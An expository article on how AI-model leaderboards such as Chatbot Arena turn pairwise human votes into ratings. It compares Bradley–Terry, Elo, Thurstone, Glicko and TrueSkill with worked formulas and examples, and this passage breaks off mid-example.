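# Do AI Model Leaderboards Change When Bradley–Terry Ratings Are Replaced by Gaussian Ones?

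## From pairwise votes to a ranking of AI models

Chatbot Arena is a public website where people compare the answers of two AI models and vote for the better one. Zheng, Sheng and colleagues (2023) published the site's first leaderboard in *Chatbot Arena* in May 2023, with ratings from the Elo system that chess federations use. The site began in the research group LMSYS and later became a company, first called LMArena and now Arena.

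*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng et al., 2024), the project's research paper, describes how the site collects votes. A visitor types a prompt of their choice, and the site draws two models and shows their answers side by side without naming them. The visitor votes for one answer, "tie" or "both are bad", and can continue the conversation before deciding. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. By January 2024, about 90,000 people had cast some 240,000 votes on about 50 models.

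Each of these votes records only that one answer beat another, or that neither did, so a leaderboard needs a way to turn them into one rating per AI model. Arena uses the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that relates the chance of winning to the difference between two ratings. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a rival leaderboard that uses it too. An older approach starts from the normal (Gaussian) distribution, and its best-known modern version is TrueSkill, which Microsoft built to match players on Xbox. Whether switching to a Gaussian method would change the order of the AI models, given the same votes, depends on which parts of Arena's method are replaced. TrueSkill differs from it in the curve that converts rating differences into chances of winning, and in half a dozen other ways.

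### From a rating gap to a win probability

In the Bradley–Terry model each AI model i has a rating Rᵢ, and the chance that i beats j depends only on the gap between their ratings:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rⱼ − Rᵢ)/400))

This formula uses the Elo scale, where a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. Statisticians usually write it as 1 / (1 + e^(ξⱼ − ξᵢ)), with the ratings ξ in logits, the natural unit of log-odds. One logit is about 173.7 Elo points. Arena adds 1000 points to every rating to make its scores look like chess ratings, which doesn't change any prediction because predictions depend only on the differences between ratings.

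The page for LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, the software package behind the leaderboards, shows sample output from a public set of about 140,000 votes. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro has a rating of 1124 and OpenAI's o3 has 1079. This 45-point gap gives Gemini a 56.4 percent chance of winning a vote against o3. A version of ChatGPT-4o ranks just below o3, 1.25 points behind, which gives o3 a 50.2 percent chance of winning a vote against it, or about 502 wins in 1,000 votes.

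Nobody knows the ratings in advance. The usual way to find them is maximum likelihood, which means choosing the ratings under which the recorded votes would have been most probable. Write hₜ = 1 if the left-hand model won vote t and hₜ = 0 if it lost, and let pₜ be the probability that the formula gives to a left-hand win. The quantity to maximise is

log L = Σₜ [ hₜ log pₜ + (1 − hₜ) log(1 − pₜ) ]

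This is logistic regression with one coefficient per AI model. When the log-likelihood is at its maximum, each model's number of wins equals the number the ratings predict against the opponents it met. The log-likelihood is a sum over votes, so the order of the votes doesn't affect the ratings. This kind of calculation is called a batch fit.

Elo's system works through the games one at a time. After each game the rating moves by

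Rᵢ(new) = Rᵢ + K (S − E)

where S is the result (1 for a win, ½ for a draw, 0 for a loss), E is the result that the current ratings predict, and the factor K sets the size of the step. With K = 32, a value common in chess, an o3 win over Gemini 2.5 Pro would move 18 points from Gemini to o3, while a Gemini win would move only 14 the other way. A large K gives recent games more weight. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), the post that announced Arena's move from this online update to a batch fit, points out that this suits a chess player who is still improving better than it suits an AI model whose weights stay fixed. Mathematically, each Elo update is a small step uphill on the log-likelihood above, taken for a single vote. In this form, then, Elo and Bradley–Terry have the same curve and differ in procedure.

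The psychologist Louis Thurstone had started from a different picture in 1927. Each competitor has a typical level μ, performance varies around that level along a normal curve with standard deviation σ, and the better performance on the day wins. The difference between two independent normal variables is itself normal, which gives

P(i beats j) = Φ((μᵢ − μⱼ)/√(σᵢ² + σⱼ²))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the share of a bell curve that lies below a given point. If every model has a σ of 200 points, the square root is about 283. Gemini's 45-point lead over o3 then gives it a 56.3 percent chance of winning, compared with 56.4 percent under the logistic formula.

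Bradley–Terry also fits Thurstone's picture of performance as skill plus noise. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, note that its logistic formulas follow if the noise has a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell with a longer upper tail. The two models therefore assume different shapes of noise. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, write both as one equation, in which a function of the win probability equals the difference in strength. That function is the logit for Bradley–Terry and the probit, the inverse of Φ, for Thurstone. They add that the fitted models are usually very similar, citing studies from 1967 and 1992. Those studies are good evidence about paired comparisons in general, but they predate chatbots by decades.

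Neither the logistic curve nor the normal one can represent circular preferences. If voters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of ratings reproduces their choices. Fifty models form 1,225 pairs, each with its own true win probability, and either kind of rating system has to summarise them all with 49 free numbers. Switching from the logistic curve to the normal one would therefore not answer this objection to Arena's ranking.

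### The two curves in chess

Ernst Zermelo, a German mathematician, published the logistic model now called Bradley–Terry in the late 1920s, in a study of chess. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry independently rediscovered it in 1952, as Hamilton and colleagues recount, and it was named after them.

Arpad Elo, a physics professor and chess master, returned to the normal curve. He assumed that a player's performance varies normally from game to game with a standard deviation of 200 points, so the difference between two players' performances has a standard deviation of about 283. The United States Chess Federation adopted his system in 1960, and FIDE, the world federation, followed in 1970. Later tests on chess results suggested that weaker players win more often than Elo's curve predicts. The logistic curve gives them a slightly better chance. A player rated 400 points lower has a 9.1 percent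 chance of winning under the logistic curve and a 7.9 percent chance under the normal curve. The logistic curve is also easier to calculate with, and textbooks and programmers now usually give the logistic version as the Elo formula. FIDE still uses the table that Elo derived from the normal curve.

Arena had used the logistic version of Elo, so the error curve did not change when it replaced online Elo with a Bradley–Terry fit in December 2023. A rating system's name is a poor guide to its error curve, since "Elo" can refer to either the logistic or the Gaussian version.

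### How Arena computes its ratings in late 2026

Arena still fits a Bradley–Terry model because, according to its *FAQ*, the method has a long record with paired comparisons, is quick to compute from all the votes, and easily takes extra terms. Arena counts only votes from people who have not yet seen the models' names. LMArena has released the code as an open-source package, Arena-Rank, which contains the basic model and an extension for the extra terms.

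The actual fit departs from the textbook formula in several places, including the weight of each vote. Some pairs of models are compared far more often than others, because new models arrive and old ones retire. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, since July 2025 Arena has weighted each battle in inverse proportion to how often such battles appear. If voters followed the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, this weighting would not change the ratings that the fit approaches as votes accumulate. Because real voters follow it only roughly, a model's rating depends partly on which opponents it faced and how often. The weights remove the dependence on how often each pair was compared, but they also make the ratings noisier. Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, keeps the same reweighting.

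Style control makes a bigger difference to the order. Voters tend to like long answers with plenty of formatting, and Arena tries to separate that taste from the quality of the content. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, add terms to the regression:

log-odds of a left-hand win = βᵢ − βⱼ + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + …

The β are the models' strengths. Each z measures a difference in style between the two answers, either in length or in the number of headers, bold passages or lists, and each γ measures how strongly voters respond to that difference. For length, z starts from the difference in tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) divided by the total for both answers, so 520 tokens against 500 counts as nearly equal, while 40 against 20 counts as a large gap. When Li and colleagues first fitted this model, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini dropped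 below most of the leading models, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B rose substantially. Of the style features, length had the largest effect. In August 2025 Arena made ordinary Bradley–Terry the default for its search leaderboard because style worked differently there, which implies that style control is the normal setting for chat.

In May 2026 Arena added two more terms to the regression, so that two voting biases would not affect the models' ratings. It had begun turning a tenth of its one-model chats into battles partway through the conversation. Voters in these battles favoured the model on the left, and they favoured models from the same company as the one they had been talking to.

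The basic Bradley–Terry formula has only two outcomes, so ties need a separate rule. LMSYS stated in December 2023 that Arena counts a tie as half a win and half a loss. *Chatbot Arena and the Elo rating system* (bryanyzhu, 2024) reproduces the code of that period, which gives every win a weight of 2 and every tie a weight of 1 for each side. A vote of "Both are bad" also counts as a tie. By contrast, the Bradley–Terry routine in Scorio, a package for ranking models, ignores ties.

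The choice between counting a tie as half a win and dropping it matters when ties are common, and on Arena they have made up more than a third of recorded votes. Suppose that A beats B 40 times, loses 20 times and ties 40 times. With half-credit, A scores 60 percent and leads by 70 Elo points. Without the ties, A wins two-thirds of the votes and leads by 120. Both methods put two models in the same order, but they can rank a field of fifty differently when some pairs tie far more often than others. Fang and colleagues also list the models of Rao and Kupper and of Davidson, which treat a tie as an outcome with its own probability.

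After the fit, Arena sorts the models by score and shows the range of ranks each could hold given the uncertainty. Some newer Arena rankings have a different basis. Agent Arena scores models on signals from working sessions, such as how reliably they use a command line. The AutoEvals described in Arena's *Product Changelog* rank models using reward models, AI systems trained on past votes to predict what people prefer.

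### What a switch to TrueSkill would change

Someone who downloads Arena's votes and runs them through a standard TrueSkill program changes all of the following at once.

| Choice | Arena's chat leaderboard | Standard TrueSkill |
|---|---|---|
| Error curve | Logistic | Normal |
| Processing | Batch fit of all votes | Online update after each match |
| Prior on skill | None in the published likelihood | A normal distribution, the same for every newcomer |
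| Skill over time | Fixed for each model version | May drift between matches |
| Ties | Half a win and half a loss (as stated in 2023) | A separate outcome, for performances within a set margin |
| Extra terms and weights | Style, position and company terms; reweighted votes | None |
| Score for ranking | Fitted rating | Often the conservative score, μ − 3σ |

If the two lists then disagree, the curve is only one possible cause. Style control alone changed the order of well-known models while the curve stayed logistic, so comparing Arena's published chat ranking with TrueSkill on raw votes mostly tests something other than the curve.

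The prior matters most for models with few votes. If a newcomer has won all ten of its battles, maximum likelihood cannot give it a finite rating, because a higher rating always makes ten straight wins more probable. TrueSkill starts the newcomer at the average, and the ten wins raise its rating by a limited amount. Arena largely avoids the problem by collecting at least 1,000 votes before it lists a model.

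The score in the last row can reorder a ranking even when the votes, the curve and the fit stay the same. The sample from LMArena includes a variance for each rating, so one can subtract three standard errors from every Bradley–Terry rating and sort again. An early preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro, dated 6 May, is sixth in the original list with 1074.8 points, just ahead of DeepSeek-R1 (1074.5) and Grok 3 (1071.3). Its rating is less certain than theirs, so the subtraction lowers it more, to 1059.1, and it drops to eighth, behind DeepSeek-R1 (1063.3) and Grok 3 (1059.7).

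### Gaussian noise and Gaussian belief

TrueSkill makes two separate Gaussian assumptions. The first, Gaussian performance noise, comes from Thurstone and says that a model's quality in a single comparison varies along a normal curve. This variation arises because a model answers some prompts better than others and voters differ in taste, so more votes don't reduce it. The second, Gaussian belief, represents the estimate of a model's skill as a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, where σ shrinks as votes come in. The literature uses σ for both the spread of performances, in Thurstone's formula, and the uncertainty about skill, in the conservative score.

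TrueSkill assumes both normal noise in performance and a normal belief about each player's strength. A batch fit of Thurstone's model assumes only the normal noise. Glicko, which the statistician Mark Glickman devised in 1995 to improve on Elo's chess ratings, assumes only the normal belief. It gives each player a rating and a rating deviation, which is the standard deviation of that belief. A rating of 1500 with a deviation of 50 means that the player's true strength is probably between 1402 and 1598. New players start with a deviation of 350, which shrinks as they play and grows again during long inactivity.

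The deviation takes the place of Elo's fixed K. A player with a large deviation moves a long way after one result, and an established player hardly moves. The opponent's deviation counts as well, since beating someone of unknown strength is weak evidence. Glicko handles this by shrinking the rating gap before it computes the expected result:

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−g(Rᵢ − Rⱼ)/400))

The factor g is about 0.99 for an opponent with a deviation of 50 and about 0.67 for a newcomer. The curve is still the Bradley–Terry logistic curve. A later version, Glicko-2, adds a measure of how erratic each player's results are.

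Glicko is therefore a useful check on claims about Gaussian ratings. Michigan Engineering (2025) reports that a University of Michigan team compared several systems for ranking language models and found Glicko's results the most consistent, especially when some models had far more comparisons than others. Bradley–Terry was accurate in their tests only when models had similar numbers of comparisons, and otherwise could overrate a new model. These results may well support Gaussian beliefs, which hold back a rating until the votes have accumulated, but they cannot be evidence for the normal error curve, because Glicko does not use one.

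## How TrueSkill turns votes into ratings

TrueSkill combines Thurstone's normal error curve with a Glicko-style belief about each player. Microsoft launched it with the Xbox 360 in November 2005, and Herbrich, Minka and Graepel (2006) published the method in *TrueSkill*. The algorithm can handle teams and games with many players, but a leaderboard vote is a match between two players, so the update takes only a few lines of algebra.

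### The model of a single vote

For each AI model i, TrueSkill stores the mean μᵢ and standard deviation σᵢ of a Gaussian distribution over the model's true skill sᵢ. Each new model starts with μ = 25 and σ = 25/3 (about 8.33), so three standard deviations either side of the mean span 0 to 50.

The performance noise around sᵢ has standard deviation β, which is the same for every model and is 25/6 (about 4.17) by default. *TrueSkill Through Time* (Landfried and Mocskos, 2025) describes β as the scale of the ratings, because a skill advantage of one β means a 76 percent chance of winning, whatever the two ratings are.

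As in Thurstone's model, the better performance wins. Call the winner 1 and the loser 2, and let d be the winner's performance minus the loser's. Before the vote, d has a normal distribution with mean μ₁ − μ₂ and variance

c² = 2β² + σ₁² + σ₂²

The 2β² is performance noise, and the other two terms are uncertainty about skill.

The vote then shows that d was positive, but not how large it was. TrueSkill therefore cuts off the part of the bell curve below zero, leaving a truncated normal distribution. Arena's voters don't report a margin of victory, and *Ranking and Matchmaking* (Graepel and Herbrich, 2006) defends ignoring it in games, because a rating that counted it would punish a player who takes risks to catch up.

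### From the vote to new ratings

A truncated normal distribution is not itself normal, and neither is the exact updated belief about either model's skill. Winn notes in *A solution*, a section of an online machine learning textbook, that the exact belief takes four parameters to describe after one game instead of two, and that the number would keep growing with more games. TrueSkill avoids this by moment matching, which replaces the exact distribution with the normal distribution that has the same mean and variance.

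To find them, first express the winner's lead before the vote in units of c:

t = (μ₁ − μ₂)/c

With φ for the height of the standard normal curve and Φ for the area below a point, the two correction functions are

v(t) = φ(t)/Φ(t)

w(t) = v(t) · (v(t) + t)

After the vote, d has mean (μ₁ − μ₂) + c·v(t) and variance c²(1 − w(t)). v determines how far the ratings move, and w determines how much uncertainty the vote removes. Both are larger when the result is more surprising. For example, v is 0.80 if the two models had equal ratings, 2.37 if the winner's rating was 2c below the loser's, and 0.06 if it was 2c above.

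There are several possible explanations for the win: the winner may be better than its rating, the loser may be worse, or one of them may have had an unusual day. The algorithm divides the shift in d among these explanations in proportion to the variance that each contributed to c². This gives the update formulas:

μ₁(new) = μ₁ + (σ₁²/c) · v(t)

μ₂(new) = μ₂ − (σ₂²/c) · v(t)

σᵢ²(new) = σᵢ² · [1 − (σᵢ²/c²) · w(t)], for i = 1 and 2

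For a single match between two players, these are the exact mean and variance of the new beliefs. TrueSkill then approximates by replacing each belief with a Gaussian that has the same mean and variance before the next match.

The factor σᵢ²/c scales the rating change, as K does in Elo and much as the rating deviation does in Glicko. Winn gives an example with β = 5 in which Jill, a newcomer with μ = 120 and σ = 40, beats Fred, an established player with μ = 100 and σ = 5. Jill's rating rises by 20.1 points to 140.1 and her σ falls to 28.5, while Fred loses only 0.3 points under the formulas. In Elo's system, Fred would lose as many points as Jill gained.

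### The first match between two newcomers

Suppose two new AI models meet at the default settings, with no ties or drift. Then c² = 2 × 17.36 + 2 × 69.44 = 173.6, so c is about 13.18. The ratings are equal, so t = 0, v = 0.798 and w = 0.637.

The expected difference in performance rises from zero to c·v, about 10.5 points. Uncertainty about the winner's skill makes up 40 percent of c², so the winner gains 40 percent of the 10.5 points, or 4.2, and rises to 29.2. The loser drops by the same amount, to 20.8. Performance noise accounts for the remaining 20 percent. Each model's variance falls from 69.4 to 51.8, so each σ is now about 7.19.

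Lee (2018), in the documentation for the Python package *TrueSkill*, gives slightly different numbers for the same match, 29.396 and 20.604, with σ at 7.171. They differ because the package's defaults allow for ties in 10 percent of matches and for a little drift in skill.

### What a TrueSkill point is worth in Elo points

To compare these numbers with Arena's, one can match the two error curves where they are steepest, at even odds. On the Elo scale the logistic curve has slope

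ln(10)/(4 × 400) = 0.00144 per Elo point

so each Elo point adds about 0.144 percentage points to the chance of winning. For two models whose skills are known, TrueSkill's curve is Φ((s₁ − s₂)/(√2·β)). Its slope at even odds is

φ(0)/(√2·β) = 0.3989/5.893 = 0.0677 per TrueSkill point

or about 6.8 percentage points. Dividing the second slope by the first gives 47.0, so one TrueSkill point at the default β is worth about 47 Elo points.

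One β then comes to 196 Elo points, close to the 200 that Arpad Elo chose for the spread of a chess player's performances. The starting σ is about 392 Elo points. The newcomer's first win raises its rating by 198 Elo points, compared with 16 under Elo with K = 32. Gemini 2.5 Pro's 45-point lead over o3 in LMArena's sample converts to 0.96 TrueSkill points, and o3's lead over the ChatGPT-4o version just below it converts to 0.027. Those last two models will appear tied if TrueSkill ratings are printed to one decimal place.

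The conversion is accurate only near even odds, because the two curves have different tails. A lead of 10 TrueSkill points means a 95.5 percent chance of winning. On the logistic curve, that chance corresponds to a lead of 531 Elo points, but the conversion gives 470.

### Ties and the draw margin

When ties are possible, TrueSkill uses a draw margin, ε. A model wins only if its performance beats the other's by more than ε, and any smaller difference is a tie. The user sets ε by choosing p, the chance of a tie between two equally skilled models:

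ε = √2·β·Φ⁻¹((1 + p)/2)

The package's default draw probability, p, is 10 percent, which makes the margin ε about 0.74 points, or 35 Elo points. This is too narrow for Arena, where 30 to 40 percent of votes are ties, according to *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). A tie rate of 35 percent needs a margin of 2.67 points. Landfried and Mocskos note that setting p to the observed tie rate is a shortcut, since that rate also depends on how unequal the models are. Winn's *Extensions to the core model* suggests estimating ε from the results instead.

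After a win, the formulas stay the same except that t − ε/c replaces t in v and w. This makes a win count for more when ties are common, which Moser (2010), in *The Math Behind TrueSkill*, explains by saying that a win was then less likely to begin with. In the match between two newcomers, the winner gains 4.2 points if ties are impossible and 4.9 if p is 35 percent. After a tie, the algorithm cuts the bell curve on both sides and keeps the strip between −ε and ε. With e = ε/c, the correction to the first model's mean uses

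v(tie) = [φ(−e − t) − φ(e − t)] / [Φ(e − t) − Φ(−e − t)]

If the first model had the higher rating, this is negative, so a tie pulls the two ratings together. If the ratings were equal, neither moves, but both uncertainties fall further than they would after a win, because a tie limits the difference in performance from above and below, while a win limits it from only one side. In Lee's package, two newcomers end with σ = 6.458 if they tie and 7.171 if one beats the other.

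Arena said in 2023 that it counted a tie as half a win and half a loss. This method also pulls the two models' ratings together, but it needs no draw margin, and in a Bradley–Terry fit a tie gives as much information about the gap between two models as a win does. According to Microsoft Research, Glicko treats ties the same way, so a rating system can use Gaussian beliefs without a draw margin.

Take again the pair in which A beats B 40 times, loses 20 times and ties 40 times. Half-credit gave A a lead of 70 Elo points, and dropping the ties gave 120. Fitting Thurstone's model with a draw margin to all 100 votes at once gives a lead of 1.73 TrueSkill points, about 82 Elo points, with ε at 3.2. If ε stays at the default for 10 percent ties, the lead is only about 62. The error curve is the same in both of these fits, so a 20-point difference comes from one setting that a user may never have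 looked at. (The 82 points are a lead in underlying performance. The fitted model still predicts A's 40 wins, 20 losses and 40 ties exactly.)

The draw margin also makes the chance of a tie depend only on the gap in skill. Microsoft Research acknowledges that this is false in chess, where professionals draw more often than beginners. Tang and colleagues question this assumption for AI models too.

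### Drift

An early version of the system had no drift, and some beta testers' ratings got stuck at low values even though the players had improved a lot. Winn explains in *Allowing the skills to vary* that without drift, the model treats a player's skill as fixed, so the update after each game only narrows the estimate of that skill. Once σ is small, each new result hardly moves the rating.

The remedy was to add a little uncertainty before each match:

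σᵢ² → σᵢ² + τ²

The original paper calls this parameter γ, and later software calls it τ. It equals one hundredth of the starting σ, or 0.083 points. The addition has a negligible effect on a newcomer's variance, but it raises the variance of an established model with σ = 0.25 by 11 percent before every vote. As a result, σ never shrinks to zero, and recent votes count for more than old ones.

Winn tested the change on simulated games among 100 players. One player, Elliot, improved in steps, while the other 99 had fixed skills. Without drift, Elliot's rating lagged far behind his true skill, and the stated uncertainty was too narrow to include it. With drift, his rating followed his true skill much more closely.

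The default τ of 0.083 is large compared with the gaps between AI models at the top of a leaderboard. It equals 3.9 Elo points, three times o3's lead over ChatGPT-4o. TrueSkill applies it before every vote, whereas Glicko widens its uncertainty with time not played. A model that appears in 10,000 votes in a month therefore gets a hundred times as much added variance as one that appears in 100, although there is no reason to think that its weights have changed more.

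### The conservative score

Xbox leaderboards rank players by the conservative score, μ − 3σ. A newcomer starts at 25 − 3 × 8.33 = 0. After the first match above, the winner's score is 7.6 and the loser's is −0.8. In an example from Microsoft Research, a player with μ = 30 and σ = 5 scores 15, while a friend with μ = 28 and σ = 2 scores 22 and ranks higher.

Herbrich and colleagues wanted the top places to go only to players who were very good with high certainty. They call the score, μ − 3σ, the 1 percent lower quantile of the belief, a level that the true skill exceeds with 99 percent probability. The score is stricter than that, because the 1 percent quantile of a normal distribution is μ − 2.33σ, and the chance that the true skill lies below μ − 3σ is only about 0.13 percent.

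Because of drift, a player's score can fall after a win. One Xbox player won a race against three lower-ranked opponents and dropped about 50 places. Microsoft Research replied that this was not a bug. The win was so predictable that it barely raised μ, while drift had already raised σ, so the score fell.

Lee's documentation recommends sorting a leaderboard by the conservative score, μ − 3σ, rather than by μ.

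### What Xbox needed and what a leaderboard needs

Microsoft designed TrueSkill mainly for matchmaking. A game is more fun when either side could win, so the system had to find a new player's skill level quickly. Microsoft Research estimates that this takes at least about 12 games per player in two-player matches and 3 in an eight-player free-for-all. It takes 91 when two teams of eight play each other, because the result of a team game gives little information about any one member. In practice, it can take up to three times as many games.

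These figures come from an idealised calculation in which the better player always wins and each two-player result supplies one bit of information. Sorting n players then takes about 2·log₂(n) games each, or 11 for a field of 50. Votes between closely matched AI models supply much less information. If o3 wins 50.2 percent of its votes against ChatGPT-4o, a single vote supplies roughly a hundred-thousandth of a bit about which is better. Rapid convergence therefore places a new model in the right part of the table, but doesn't settle how it ranks against its neighbours.

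By the time a model appears in Arena's ranking, it has already played many games. Winn's Halo 2 data contain 5,915 two-player games among 1,650 players, or about seven games each. Arena's 240,000 votes on 50 models in early 2024 averaged 9,600 per model. At the default settings, the starting belief holds less information than one vote against an evenly matched, well-established opponent. After 1,000 votes, the starting belief has almost no influence, and without drift σ would be about 0.23, or 11 Elo points.

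Most AI models don't improve with practice, because their weights are fixed. But companies can change the models they host without notice, so LMArena tries to pin specific versions. Skill drift makes some sense for a model name that covers a series of unannounced updates. *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* (Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil, 2024) explains that an online score adapts when the data change but never converges, while a batch score converges if there is a fixed true value.

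Winn explains that Microsoft used online updates because, with millions of games a day, it could not refit every player's whole history after each result. It instead kept only μ and σ for each player and accepted that the order of games would affect the ratings. LMArena has every vote on file and far fewer competitors, so it can refit everything. TrueSkill Through Time, a later version, also uses the full history.

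An ordinary Arena vote has one model on each side, so teams are irrelevant. They matter when an AI agent combines a language model with tools and a software framework, and someone wants to rate the parts separately. Even then, a leaderboard doesn't need Gaussian noise, since Angelopoulos and colleagues report a project that ranks such parts jointly with a batch extension of Bradley–Terry.

In the original tests, Herbrich and colleagues compared TrueSkill with Elo on games from the Halo 2 beta. In two-player matches, TrueSkill predicted the wrong winner 32.4 percent of the time and Elo 33.2 percent. They then tested each system on the fifth of games that the other rated as most evenly matched. On these games, TrueSkill was wrong 30.8 percent of the time and Elo 40.6 percent. The Elo system in these tests also used the normal curve, so this substantial advantage must have come from other parts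 of TrueSkill, most likely from tracking uncertainty.

Microsoft justifies the normal curve mostly on computational grounds. The sum of several normal performances is also normal, which makes team results easy to handle, whereas Microsoft Research says a logistic model would need a lot of computation for team and multiplayer games. It also says that for two-player matches, the Glicko and TrueSkill update formulas look different but perform very similarly.

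## What changes when only the error curve changes

Isolating the error curve takes two fits that are alike in everything else. In the comparisons below, both are batch fits by maximum likelihood to the same votes, with no prior, no drift and no draw margin, and a tie counts as half a win for each side. The only difference is the function F in

P(i beats j) = F(θᵢ − θⱼ)

Cattelan (2012), in *Models for Paired Comparison Data*, reviews models of this form, which statisticians call linear. *Optimal Pairwise Comparison Procedures for Subjective Evaluation* (2025), a paper on perceptual tests of qualities such as loudness, treats the logistic and normal versions as two cases of one generalised linear model. In most regression software, you can therefore switch between them by changing one setting.

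Some results are the same under either curve. A model that has won every vote gets an infinite rating in both fits, as Cattelan notes. Neither fit can get stuck at a local maximum below the best one, because both curves are strictly log-concave. *A General Pairwise Comparison Model for Extremely Sparse Networks* (2020) uses this property to show that both kinds of rating approach the true values even when most pairs never meet, provided the curve is right. With only two models, the one that won more votes gets the higher rating under either curve, because both curves pass through 50 percent at a gap of zero, so a rank reversal requires at least three models.

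### How close the curves are

The gap x in Thurstone's formula is in probits, which are standard deviations of the difference between two performances. The logistic formula uses logits. If one probit counts as 1.702 logits, the two curves nearly coincide, and Φ(x) and the logistic function of 1.702x differ by at most about 0.95 percentage points. The gap between the curves reaches about that size where the logistic curve gives the stronger model a 72.5 percent chance of winning and the normal curve gives it 71.6 percent. It does so again far out in the tail, where the logistic curve gives 97.0 percent and the normal curve gives 97.9 percent.

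Multiplying every rating by 1.702, or by any other positive number, leaves the order alone. If one multiplier matched the curves exactly, the two fits would be stretched copies of each other and no pair could ever swap. But the multiplier that converts probits to logits depends on the win rate:

| Win rate | Gap in logits | Gap in probits | Ratio | Normal curve's weight on a surprise (even odds = 1) |
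|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.405 | 0.253 | 1.60 | 1.01 |
| 75% | 1.099 | 0.674 | 1.63 | 1.06 |
| 90% | 2.197 | 1.282 | 1.71 | 1.22 |
| 95% | 2.944 | 1.645 | 1.79 | 1.36 |
| 99% | 4.595 | 2.326 | 1.98 | 1.69 |

If the curves are matched at even odds, as in the earlier conversion of TrueSkill points, one probit equals about 277 Elo points. A 60 percent win rate means a lead of 70 Elo points on either curve. A 90 percent win rate means a lead of 382 points on the logistic curve and 355 on the normal one, and a 99 percent win rate means 798 and 645.

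These differences are large, but most of them cancel out in a ranking. If two leading models both get their ratings from 90 percent win rates against the same older models, switching to the normal curve lowers both ratings by about 27 points and leaves their order unchanged. The order of two neighbours in the table can change when their ratings come from different win rates against different opponents.

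### The likelihood equations

Let wᵢⱼ be the number of votes in which i beat j, and nᵢⱼ the number of votes between them. For any curve F, the log-likelihood is

log L = Σ over pairs [ wᵢⱼ log F(θᵢ − θⱼ) + wⱼᵢ log(1 − F(θᵢ − θⱼ)) ]

Write Fᵢⱼ for the predicted win probability and fᵢⱼ for the slope of the curve at that gap. A single pair contributes wᵢⱼ fᵢⱼ/Fᵢⱼ − wⱼᵢ fᵢⱼ/(1 − Fᵢⱼ) to the derivative with respect to θᵢ. Putting the two fractions over a common denominator and setting the total to zero gives, for every model i,

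Σⱼ (wᵢⱼ − nᵢⱼFᵢⱼ) · fᵢⱼ / [Fᵢⱼ(1 − Fᵢⱼ)] = 0

The bracket on the left is i's wins in that pairing minus the wins the ratings predict, and the fraction is the weight on that difference.

The logistic curve has the special property that its slope equals F(1 − F). The weight is therefore 1 in every pairing, and the equation reduces to

Σⱼ wᵢⱼ = Σⱼ nᵢⱼFᵢⱼ

which is the rule from the first section, that each model's actual wins equal its predicted wins. Ten unexpected wins count the same whether they came against an equal or against a hopeless opponent.

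For the normal curve the weight doesn't cancel:

Σⱼ (wᵢⱼ − nᵢⱼΦᵢⱼ) · φᵢⱼ / [Φᵢⱼ(1 − Φᵢⱼ)] = 0

The last column of the table gives this weight relative to its value at even odds. Ten wins more than expected in a 90–10 pairing count as much as 12.2 in an even pairing, and ten in a 99–1 pairing count as much as 16.9.

The same difference affects single votes. In a Bradley–Terry fit, the pull of one vote on a rating is the result minus the prediction, so it never exceeds 1. When a 99 percent favourite loses, the pull is 0.99, about twice the 0.5 from a loss at even odds. Under the normal curve, the pull of a loss is φ/(1 − Φ), which is TrueSkill's correction v for an underdog's win. This pull is 2.67 when the 99 percent favourite loses, 3.3 times the 0.80 from a loss at even odds, and it keeps growing with the gap. A careless vote against a much stronger model therefore distorts the ratings more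 in a normal fit.

### When every pair meets equally often

Because Bradley–Terry matches total wins, it ranks players by their average win rates when every pair is equally likely to meet. *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (Tang, Wang and Jin, 2025) proves this for the limit of unlimited games, without assuming that the results follow the logistic curve.

The proof is short. Let Pᵢⱼ be the true chance that i beats j, and let qⱼ be the share of matches in which j is the opponent. With σ for the logistic function, the likelihood equation becomes

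Σⱼ qⱼPᵢⱼ = Σⱼ qⱼσ(θᵢ − θⱼ)

The left side is i's average win rate. The right side is an increasing function of θᵢ, and this function is the same for every player because everyone faces the same mix of opponents. (The calculation also matches each player against itself, which adds the same half-win share to everyone under uniform match-making.) A higher win rate therefore always means a higher rating. The formal version also allows some players to play more than others, as long as the chance that i meets j is the product of a frequency for i and a frequency for j.

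The average win rate gives the right order if the stronger player of any two does at least as well as the weaker one against every opponent, but it may not if the results satisfy only the looser condition that the stronger player wins their direct match more often than not.

Cattelan's review includes a small set of real votes in which nearly every pair was compared equally often. In it, 303 students at the Vienna University of Economics chose between six universities, two at a time, for a semester abroad. All of them answered every pairing except Paris–Milan, which 91 overlooked. Cattelan's fit of Thurstone's model, which counts each "no preference" as half a vote for each university, ranks London first, followed by Paris, Barcelona, St. Gallen, Milan and Stockholm. A Bradley–Terry fit to the same counts gives the same order. With Stockholm at zero in both fits, the other five Bradley–Terry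 ratings are 1.61 to 1.63 times the Thurstone ratings, so the two sets differ almost entirely in scale.

The closest pair in that list is Barcelona and St. Gallen. St. Gallen won the direct comparison 144 to 134, but Barcelona scored 708.5 points over all its pairings and St. Gallen 703, so Bradley–Terry must rank Barcelona first. The normal fit also ranks Barcelona first, by 0.008 probits, or about 2 Elo points.

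It did not have to agree. The theorem's proof breaks down for the normal curve, because the weights depend on both players and no longer drop out of the sum. Take four models and 1,000 votes on each pair:

| Pairing | Result |
|---|---|
| C against D | 500–500 |
| C against V, a weak model | 990–10 |
| D against V | 900–100 |
| C against S, a strong model | 200–800 |
| D against S | 300–700 |
| S against V | 980–20 |

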